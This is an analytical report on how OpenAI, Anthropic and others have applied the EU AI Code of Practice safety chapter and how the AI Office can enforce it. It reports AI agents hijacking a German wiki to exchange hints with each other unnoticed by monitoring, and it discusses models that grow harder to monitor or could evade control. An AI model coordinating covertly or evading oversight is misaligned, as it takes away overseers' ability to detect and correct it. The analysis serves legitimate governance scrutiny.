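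Two other incidents at OpenAI show how uncertain the threshold is. Between 11 May and 2 July 2026, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems took over DseWiki, a German website for software developers, and used it to leave each other results and hints. Four security researchers attributed 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). The Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but would not say when. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that nobody has demonstrated any theft or measurable harm, so none of the deadlines clearly applies. Outside researchers discovered the takeover, which existing monitoring had missed.

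A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* that OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. OpenAI may have judged it not serious enough to report, and the law is unclear enough to make that judgement hard to refute.

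In November Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said that companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. On 6 November the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe.

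## How signatories have applied the chapter

### Who signed and who refused

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. On 9 September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It listed xAI, the developer of the Grok models, separately because xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Some earlier signatories are no longer listed. Accexible, for example, was on the Commission's April 2026 list but not on the September one, which includes no reason for the change.

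The list doesn't show how many companies apply the chapter. The European Commission says signing the chapter is optional for a company that neither has nor plans a systemic-risk model. Many of the smaller signatories probably have no such model.

Companies gave different reasons for their decisions. OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* presented the company's signature as a continuation of safety work it had published since 2023. Anthropic wrote that the Code's mandatory frameworks build on its own Responsible Scaling Policy. Google signed but warned that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). xAI said in a statement, also quoted by The Decoder, that part of the Code promotes safety but other parts would badly harm innovation, and that the copyright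 provisions were "clearly over-reach". Meta rejected the whole Code as too restrictive and said it set Europe "down the wrong path", TechInformed reported. No Chinese company was on the first list of signatories, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba was on the September 2026 list.

So even a company that disliked the rest of the Code accepted this chapter. It may have seemed easy to accept because the leading developers already had safety frameworks. That can't be the whole explanation, since Meta had one too and did not sign. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) dates version 1.1 of Meta's framework to 14 July 2025, four days after the Commission published the Code. Still, because these frameworks already existed, a signature is weak evidence that the chapter changed what a company does. The documents that signatories have written since signing are better evidence.

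### METR's example of a Framework

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the chapter. It covers the same topics, from identifying risks and setting tiers to reporting incidents and keeping records. Most usefully, it lists the safeguards the company must have in place for each tier before it develops a model in that tier, uses it internally, or releases it.

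A model reaches the sample cyber tier if it has a 50% success rate on offensive hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company needs security at RAND's third level. Before releasing it, the company must verify the identity of customers who want the advanced hacking abilities and monitor for criminal use. It must also filter the model's inputs and outputs and train it to refuse harmful requests, and an outsider could check most of these conditions.

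The biological tier, which has no test score of its own, covers help with weapons that could kill more than 100 people. METR presumes a model has reached it if the model does as well on relevant benchmarks as three 2025 models (Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think) whose developers had taken a precautionary approach to the same risk. The company must then verify that thousands of hours of red-teaming cannot produce a universal jailbreak. Few models of that period would have passed, since the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested up to October 2025.

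METR also includes a tier for AI research, which a model reaches if it succeeds half the time on machine-learning projects that take experts at least eight hours. A precise tier like this is easier to check than a vague one but goes out of date sooner. By June 2026, METR's most cautious estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours. That estimate came from a different mix of tasks and was very uncertain, but it suggests a developer who copied the tier in August 2025 might have needed a higher one within a year.

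METR leaves a placeholder for harmful manipulation and reminds the company to define a measurable tier. It also warns that its sample safeguards may not be sufficient and that the document does not necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI and Anthropic each keep a voluntary policy and a separate document for regulators. OpenAI's voluntary policy is the Preparedness Framework. On 28 May 2026, it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how its practices meet new laws in California and the EU. This document is the public summary of the Framework that the chapter requires.

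Anthropic's voluntary policy is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), now in version 3.4. Anthropic introduced a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties shortly before California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic describes this framework as having tiers for cyber offence, CBRN weapons, sabotage and loss of control, without mentioning manipulation.

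The table compares OpenAI's regulatory summary with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The two documents have different purposes, so an omission from the RSP does not mean that Anthropic is failing to comply.

| Question | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Anthropic's RSP 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Which specified risks have tiers? | Cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control, with three tiers each | Chemical and biological weapons, and two thresholds related to loss of control |
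| Are the tiers measurable? | Verbal descriptions, without the test scores behind them | Mostly verbal, with some numbers for automated research |
| What happens when a model reaches one? | Safeguards in proportion to the risk, but no list for each tier | A company plan for each threshold |
| Is there a marginal-risk clause? | No | Yes, with extra approval |

OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as "exploratory" and sets out no tier for it. It estimates the probability and severity of harm only for the other three specified risks. The chapter requires tiers and estimates for all four, so the published text falls short. The unredacted Framework could contain more, but it is unlikely to include a finished tier, because OpenAI writes that it is still at an early stage of developing an approach.

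OpenAI argues that monitoring a model after release deals with manipulation better than testing it beforehand. This is reasonable because the harm depends so much on how many people use the model, but it would justify a tier that includes the number of users rather than no tier. Google DeepMind added a capability level for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, so writing one is possible.

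OpenAI's summary covers only the four specified risks. Its definition of systemic risk includes, as one example, contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A company that looks for risks of that kind is unlikely to find hiring discrimination, which harms people through thousands of small decisions.

Few of OpenAI's tiers are defined precisely enough for an outsider to judge whether a model has reached them. A model is in the third cyber tier if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems". The summary does not define "many". OpenAI sets test scores in advance that indicate a model may have reached a new tier, but it leaves them out of the summary and makes the final decision by "holistic judgment". A model in the third tier for loss of control can evade human control without monitoring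 reliably detecting it, so OpenAI can trust its own tests less as a model approaches this tier.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is more quantitative. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A model also crosses it if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the fastest extended rate it had seen without much help from AI, and finds it plausible that automated research was a main cause. Anthropic clarified or revised this definition in April and July 2026, and acknowledges that it has been difficult to apply. Numbers make a threshold easier to debate, but evaluators still have to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI.

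The documents also differ in how specifically they describe the safeguards that follow when a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic's plan for the first biological threshold includes filters, access controls for trusted users, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and security controls. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model until its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but an outsider can't predict which safeguards it would use. The chapter requires a Framework to outline the safeguards for each tier, so the AI Office should have that outline.

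OpenAI's summary has no marginal-risk clause, although the Preparedness Framework of April 2025 had one that allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under the RSP, Anthropic may rely partly on marginal risk when the risk from the whole industry is high. It must then publish an analysis of its competitors' models and safeguards and explain how the comparison affected its decision. If marginal risk plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

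This partly meets the conditions the AI Office discussed with signatories in July 2026, since it provides evidence and a procedure, but it does not limit the clause to exceptional circumstances. Version 3.4 took effect nine days before that meeting, and METR's *Published company policies* still listed it as the latest version on 19 November. Anthropic may have a stricter rule in its Framework for the AI Office, but it has not changed its voluntary policy to match.

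### Standing duties in OpenAI's summary

OpenAI follows the chapter closely on some standing duties. It reassesses its framework every 12 months, plans to correct any failure to follow the Code, and considers updating the Model Reports of its most capable models every six months.

Elsewhere, OpenAI's wording is weaker than the chapter's. OpenAI writes that it "may" obtain input from external experts, including independent evaluators, whereas the chapter requires outside evaluators unless an exemption applies. It says it "may from time to time" run lighter-touch evaluations, which the chapter makes a regular part of development. It also skips the six-month update if a model's capabilities have not "materially changed", but a model could become more dangerous without becoming more capable, for example by gaining access to customers' email accounts. OpenAI might still do everything it should,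 but because of this wording, nobody could use the public document to show that it had fallen short.

OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides OpenAI's systemic-risk models in the Union, is responsible for complying with the EU rules. Its board of directors oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. This gives the AI Office a clear legal counterpart, but the people who train the models work for other parts of the group. The summary does not specify whether the Irish board has the power to stop a release that the American parent wants.

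### Two tier decisions in September 2026

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. The company began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

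The decision fits Measure 4.2, which lists restricted access among the ways to deal with an unacceptable risk. OpenAI had also acted before release. Reuters reported that in August the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and that it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. The chapter's rule covers development and internal use as well as sale, so this was the right time to act.

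Measure 4.1 is more of a problem because it requires at least one tier that the model has not reached. OpenAI's EU summary has only three cyber tiers, and the third has the same wording as the Critical level in the April 2025 Preparedness Framework. If Astra is in the third tier, OpenAI would need to define a higher one, or already have one in the version it gives the AI Office.

The decision also shows that placing a model in the top tier may not prevent its release. The model reached OpenAI's highest published level of danger, and OpenAI released it with restrictions. Whether the risk is acceptable therefore depends almost entirely on how well the filters work and how carefully OpenAI chooses its testers. The Model Report should contain much more information about both than the tier's name does.

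Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5, which it launched on 22 September, had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known types of weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts, perhaps a few hundred people worldwide, whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new type of weapon with such potential.

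Here Anthropic has one tier that the model has reached and one that it has not, as Measure 4.1 requires. The finding that Opus 5.5 is below CB-2 is the harder one to support because it is a negative result. The definition also leaves a wide gap between the two thresholds. A model could save a team of trained biologists years of work and still be below CB-2 if the team needed one of those experts for the final step. Anthropic revised the CB-2 definition in May, four months before the launch, to describe the threat more accurately. A provider may do this, but the AI Office would want to know whether Opus 5.5 would have reached CB-2 under the old definition.

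Under the RSP, crossing CB-2 would have fairly modest consequences. Anthropic would extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to more kinds of use and share policy recommendations with governments. It recommends much stronger security for the whole industry but does not promise to adopt it alone. These limited commitments make the threshold a weaker protection, but they also give Anthropic less reason to deny that a model has crossed it. Under the chapter, this plan would be enough only if it made the risk acceptable.

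### Anthropic's changed pause commitment

Until February 2026, Anthropic described the RSP as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It dropped this language in Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February. Anthropic (2026) said it did so because the thresholds had proved more ambiguous than expected, governments had been slow to act, and one company could hardly meet the highest requirements alone. In the policy itself, it argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

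The old promise was already weaker than it looked because, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a footnote contained an escape clause. In the first version, the clause applied only to an extreme emergency. From the second version on, it let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund were at first mainly worried about the loss of the pause commitment, which they think makes the release of a model with unacceptable risks more likely. They became more positive because Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports and safety goals, and because they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also note that Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) was more critical and recommended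 that Anthropic reverse changes made in version 3.0.

In version 3.4, Anthropic promises a delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, and Anthropic cannot yet match them. "Highly capable" means the model has crossed the threshold for automated research, so a model that reached CB-2 but not that threshold would trigger neither promise. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but this does not commit it to pausing.

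Anthropic's commitments under the Code still apply. If it concluded that a new model posed a high biological risk but that a rival would soon release a similar one, the RSP could allow it to go ahead. Anthropic would have to publish its reasoning and get approval from the board and trust. Measure 4.2 of the Code has no exception for a rival's release. Anthropic treats the two separately, writing in the RSP that it will use other documents where legal requirements exceed or differ from the policy.

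Anthropic's new policy might make the chapter easier to enforce. The company promises to acknowledge in its Risk Reports when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the danger from other companies' models. If Anthropic published such a finding, it would have to explain to the AI Office, in its Model Report, why the same risk was acceptable.

The looser policy could still weaken the chapter in two ways. First, the chapter obliges Anthropic to hold back a model whose risks are unacceptable, but Anthropic has a large say in which risks those are because it writes its own risk acceptance criteria. It could try to include a model's benefits or the behaviour of rivals in its definition of an acceptable risk, though the AI Office could reject that definition. Second, the chapter judges many measures partly by best practice among providers, and Williams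 and Freund fear that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to lower their own commitments. If enough of them did, the standard for everyone could gradually fall without any change to the Code.

### Scores for the public frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, it records a score, the passages that support it, the reasoning behind it and a suggested improvement.

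Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. The "peer ceiling", the score of a hypothetical company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion, was 54%.

| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

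The peer ceiling is highest for governance, which resembles the chapter's standing duties on responsibility and oversight. It is lowest for risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting a risk tolerance and turning it into thresholds. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can copy governance from older industries but may still have to invent methods of analysing AI risk. If so, signatories could quickly get better at their standing duties by imitating each other, but this would improve their risk tiers much less.

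All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development, and several measured their risk against that of competitors. Seven scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having an executive risk officer was also zero, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail.

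The percentages don't measure compliance with the chapter, because the criteria come from a different model of risk management and are stricter in places. For instance, they require an explicit maximum level of risk. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement, that they assessed whether a commitment was present and not how good it was, and that companies may do more or less than they write. The study also predates Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026 and OpenAI's EU summary of May 2026, so it can't show whether those documents are better.

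The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index covered more recent versions and found some of the same faults. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but these still sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision-making authority. Legal pressure seems to have led companies to write longer documents more reliably than it has led them to make measurable commitments.

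Both assessments cover only what companies publish, not the fuller documents that signatories give the AI Office. A company that shows exact thresholds only to the AI Office would therefore get the same public score as a company that has none. Anthropic shows more than the chapter requires. It publishes a redacted Risk Report every three to six months and gives the full version to at least 200 employees, who can object if they think the public version is misleading. Outside reviewers see a nearly complete version in certain cases, such as when a heavily redacted report covers a highly capable model. OpenAI has committed to publishing a changelog within 30 days of any material update to its summary, so outsiders will be able to see whether it adds a fourth cyber tier or a first manipulation tier.

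## What the AI Office can check and enforce

During the first year that providers' duties applied, the AI Office could read what signatories sent it but could not compel any provider to send more. The AI Act's enforcement provisions began to apply to general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The Commission, acting through the AI Office, can now demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines.

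Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The AI Office can therefore act now against a model released in 2026, but generally not against an older one that the same company still sells.

### From a request for information to a fine

The Commission's mildest power is to request information under Article 91. It can ask for the documentation a provider must keep and anything else it needs to assess compliance. According to Mondaq, each request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission can therefore fine a provider for a false answer even if the AI Office never proves that the model is dangerous.

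Accounts differ on what happens if a provider does not answer a request. Mondaq writes that the provider can be fined. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission first sends a second request and can fine the provider only if that also goes unanswered.

Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model itself if the information it has gathered is insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and request access through an API or other technical means, including the source code. This access matters because the released version refuses many dangerous requests, so evaluators who test only that version can't tell whether the model is unable to do something or its safeguards are preventing it.

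Article 93, as adopted in 2024, lets the Commission require three kinds of corrective measure: steps to comply with the documentation, copyright and representation duties in Articles 53 and 54; mitigation measures, if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk; and restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model. The first measure does not cover Article 55, so the Commission must evaluate a model before it can order better safeguards against a systemic risk. A regulator that cannot test models would struggle to use this power. The article sets no such condition for a recall, but without test results the Commission would find it hard to show that one was necessary.

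A provider can also offer its own mitigation measures during talks with the AI Office, and the Commission can make them binding. This may be the most likely outcome, since it spares both sides a dispute over what the evidence proves.

The strongest measures include recalling models. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September 2026, after the summer's incidents with OpenAI's agents, that the Commission could do this in extreme cases and that it was high time for providers "to get their house in order" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). According to Cornelißen, the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

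The maximum fine under Article 101 is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 3% limit applies once turnover exceeds €500 million. That is about 11 days of sales, which a large company might accept paying to release a model early. Withdrawing a model from the EU market could cost more. A provider that earns a fifth of its turnover from a model's EU sales would lose as much as the maximum fine in just under two months without them.

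Political pressure may also affect how the Commission uses these powers. Soares reports that in July 2026 President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after the Commission announced fines of €890 million against Google under the Digital Markets Act. The Commission announced the fines despite earlier American criticism of its digital rules, so such pressure does not always prevent enforcement.

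### Alerts and complaints

The scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The panel has 60 members, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The alert must describe the facts and give reasons. The Commission then informs the AI Board and decides whether to use its powers to look into the matter.

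An alert about a concrete risk can lead directly to an evaluation under Article 92. An alert about classification could help with models that match the most capable ones but were trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, since the Commission does not expect their providers to notify it. The panel needs evidence for either alert. It can ask the Commission to request information from a provider, but it must justify the request, so it needs some grounds for suspicion before it can obtain internal data.

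Companies that build on a general-purpose model can complain to the AI Office if they think its provider has broken the Act. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers. Employees may be the most useful source of information, because they can report a worrying test result that their company left out of its Model Report.

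### Signatories and other providers

The Commission enforces Article 55, and the Code is only one way to show compliance with it. The Act sets no deadline for giving the AI Office a Framework, so if a signatory is three weeks late, the AI Office would have to show that the delay was part of a failure to assess or mitigate systemic risk before it could fine the company. A late incident report is a simpler case, since Article 55 requires reports "without undue delay". The chapter's deadlines are good evidence of what signatories consider a reasonable time.

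A provider that has not signed, such as Meta, faces the same maximum fine. The main difference is how the AI Office checks compliance, since it already receives signatories' Frameworks and Model Reports. In its 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, the Commission advises non-signatories to explain their own methods of complying, for instance by comparing them with the Code. It also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Article 101 also requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

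The AI Office's first requests suggest that it does not trust a company merely because it has signed the Code. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen confirmed in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, received them. She told Euractiv that the Commission had left out some providers because it had already been in close dialogue with them. It makes more sense to send a company fewer questions because it has already answered most of them than because it has signed.

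### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in the last week of August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, dates them to 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Euractiv had already reported them on 26 August. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post Virkkunen published that weekend, quoted in The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

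One set of requests covered safety and security, and the other covered copyright and training data. A spokesman said that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). Euractiv and Mondaq report more than 30 recipients for the copyright questions alone. Virkkunen later told reporters that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received the safety questions and about 20 had received the copyright questions. Her figures are probably more reliable than Euractiv's and Mondaq's because they roughly match the spokesman's total.

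In the safety requests, the Commission asked how providers protect their models and physical infrastructure, including against theft by people or by AI. It also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what providers do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model once it is on the market. All of these questions concern the chapter's standing duties. In the questions made public, the Commission did not ask where a provider set its risk tiers or how much risk it accepts. Starting with the standing duties is sensible because whether a provider gave an outside evaluator access is a question of fact, while an argument about tiers could last for months.

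The Commission sent guidance on outside evaluation with the requests. Virkkunen said in Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* that by 9 November every company had replied and the AI Office was analysing the answers. On 6 November, the Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic which models were involved in the summer's incidents and what the companies had since changed. Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. That question is more relevant to the tiers, since a provider's evidence that it can control a model may depend on monitoring.

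As of early December 2026, no formal investigation, ordered measure or fine against a provider under these powers appears to be public. The companies' replies are not public either. Virkkunen told ECO that requests for information always come first and that investigations remain possible. The organisation SaferAI had urged the Commission to use its powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months, a period ending by about February 2027, would probably set the tone for years.

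### What the AI Office can verify

The chapter's claims vary widely in how easily an outsider can check them.

| Claim | What the AI Office needs | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The provider supplied a document on time | The document and its date | Whether the contents are accurate |
| A security control is in place | Settings, logs or an inspection | Whether it would stop a skilled attacker |
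| The model lacks a dangerous capability | Access to the least restricted version, and expert evaluators | Whether better elicitation would reveal the capability |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | The provider's reasoning | How much risk any provider should accept |

Even the security controls may be hard to inspect. Mondaq describes a power under Article 75a to inspect premises and interview people in connection with AI systems, such as a chatbot that a provider builds on its own model, but mentions no such power for the models themselves. If there is none, the AI Office would have to rely on documents, outside security reviews or the provider's cooperation to find out where the encryption keys are.

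The AI Office can more easily refute a provider's claim that a model lacks a capability than confirm it, because failing to elicit the capability in a test is only weak evidence that the model lacks it. The Office would therefore learn most from testing models that providers place just below a tier.

No test can settle how much risk a provider should accept, but the AI Office can check whether the provider considered every relevant scenario, whether its numbers match its test results, and whether competitors with similar models accept less risk. In October, Virkkunen said in cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* that a company that says its system is very dangerous should not put it on the market, although she added that such statements might be marketing. Her standard is simpler than the chapter's, which is more permissive because it takes safeguards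 into account, but it would give companies a reason to stop admitting that their models are dangerous.

### Staff and outside help

In July 2026 a Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in the regulation and compliance team. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* quotes Virkkunen as saying, in a reply to a member of the European Parliament, that the safety unit had over 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts for the AI Office, subject to the 2027 EU budget.

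By a rough calculation, testing every major model would occupy most of the AI Office's 38-person safety team. Suppose ten providers each release three major models a year, and the office tests each model for the four specified risks. If each of the 120 evaluations takes three people 20 business days, the chapter's example of adequate time, the work requires 7,200 person-days a year, or about 33 full-time staff. That would leave about five people to read Model Reports and follow up incidents. The office would therefore have little choice but to follow Touzet's advice to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models.

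The AI Office has had difficulty recruiting. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found job postings with salaries between $55,000 and $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million. At the time, the Office had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. It has since appointed the adviser, according to Mätzler.

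Contractors can fill some of the gaps. The European Commission has invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, and one part of the contract covers evaluating AI agents. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments so that it does not depend only on what providers report, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Security matters because the most informative tests use a version of the model with few safeguards, and a provider could reasonably refuse to share that version if the AI Office's computers were easier to break into than the provider's.

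### Definitions that providers write themselves

Martino Lena objects that providers write their own definitions, which more staff would not change. One of her examples comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, the document that reports its safety tests. When Astra refuses a task in a capability test, OpenAI counts the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. A model that solves 40 of 100 tasks, refuses 25 and fails the rest would score 65% under this rule and 40% if refusals counted as failures, so it would reach a tier set at 50% only under OpenAI's rule.

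OpenAI chose the more cautious rule and disclosed it, so this is not an example of bad conduct. Martino Lena argues that a reader could mistake the rule for a technical detail when it is a decision about which error is worse. In another example she takes from the same document, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor but released the model anyway, relying mainly on its alignment and promising to accept no further loss of monitorability. Better science could measure that loss more precisely but could not determine how much is too much.

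She proposes a public taxonomy in which the AI Office would list the points in a model's life at which such choices arise, perhaps following the Code's stages. Providers would state what they chose at each point and the principle behind it. The AI Office could then see which companies differ from the rest and ask why. Such a list would not stop anyone from choosing badly, and companies might learn to fill it in with stock phrases. But it would take little effort, and the AI Office need not wait for the next revision of the Code, as she suggests. It could ask every provider the same questions in requests under Article 91.

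In an open letter summarised by Uuk, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain call on the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' declarations, for instance on compute and evaluation results. They also want the EU to follow up the information requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. Finland and Estonia have also called for an independent capacity to assess the most advanced models, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*.

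Hungary wants to put EU experts inside AI companies. Its October 2026 discussion paper called for independent evaluators who have passed security checks in advance. In 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026), the Hungarian technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, said experts from the proposed Frontier AI Safety Team could join during development and testing, assess the risks, and if necessary slow or stop work on a model they consider dangerous. Tanács compared this with proposals by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but argued that voluntary commitments by companies are not enough.

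A team of experts inside a company could see tests that are left out of Model Reports, and could act before a model escapes from its test environment. This would address a gap, because the AI Office's powers over unreleased models are uncertain. But the power to stop development would probably need new legislation, since the Act exempts testing before release and Article 93 mainly covers models on the market. Most of the companies also develop their models outside the EU, so the team would need their consent or a rule making access a condition of selling in the Union. The team would also need a standard for deciding when a model is too dangerous to keep developing, which the chapter leaves to providers.

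### The case for leaving methods open

The AI Office could avoid some of these difficulties by prescribing one evaluation method for all providers, but Martino Lena considers fixed safety standards over-optimistic when the technology changes so fast. Like a common ceiling on capabilities, a compulsory test would go out of date, perhaps before a court ruled on a fine that relied on it. It might also keep providers from using a better method. Virkkunen told TVN24 that models are becoming harder to assess and that evaluators need great expertise and enough time. A small public authority is unlikely to find the best method before others do and then keep it up to date.

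Leaving methods open also makes the AI Office's job harder, because it has to understand ten companies' tests instead of one and can't easily compare the results. It could reduce this problem by adding a short private test of its own and running it the same way on every model it evaluates. Suppose two companies report similar cyber capabilities, but one model solves 30% of the private tasks and the other 60%. The AI Office would have good reason to ask whether the second company had tested its model hard enough, though it would not know which model was dangerous.

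## How errors in testing, safeguards and documents combine

A test can miss a dangerous capability, a safeguard can fail, and a document can be complete but wrong. How much each error matters depends on what else relies on the part that failed. If a provider adds a filter only after a test finds a dangerous capability, a test that misses the capability also leaves the model without the filter. Requiring the provider to filter, monitor and report regardless of the test result may allow the mistake to be caught.

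### A worked example

In this invented example, a new model has a 20% chance of having a dangerous capability. If it has one, the tests miss it 25% of the time. Safeguards fail 10% of the time. A release is unsafe if the model has the capability and no working safeguard against its misuse.

Suppose the provider adds safeguards only when tests find the capability, and releases the model either way. The chance that the capability exists and the tests miss it is 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05, and all such models are released without safeguards. The chance that the capability exists and the tests find it is 0.15. Safeguards fail in a tenth of those cases, which adds 0.015. Under this rule, the total chance of releasing a model with the capability and no working safeguards is therefore 0.065.

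| Rule | Calculation | Chance of unsafe release |
|---|---|---|
| Add safeguards after detection, then release | 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.10 | 0.065 |
| Withhold detected models, release the rest without safeguards | 0.20 × 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Put safeguards on every model and release all of them | 0.20 × 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Put safeguards on every model and withhold detected ones | 0.05 × 0.10 | 0.005 |
| The same, but safeguards fail 60% of the time when tests have missed the capability | 0.05 × 0.60 | 0.03 |

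Under the first rule, missed capabilities account for more than three quarters of the risk. Perfect safeguards would reduce the total only to 0.05, whereas halving the tests' miss rate would reduce it to about 0.043. Under the third rule, the miss rate makes no difference, because no safeguard depends on the tests.

The last two rows differ only in whether the errors are independent. If evaluators missed a capability because they hadn't thought of a certain kind of attack, the people who built the filter probably hadn't either. A provider that tests its filter only against dangers it knows about would measure the 10% failure rate and miss the 60% rate.

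The third rule looks much better than the first, but 80% of the models in the example don't have the capability. Safeguards on those models cost money and block some legitimate requests without preventing any harm. This is the main argument for linking safeguards to capabilities.

### Where the chapter's duties fit

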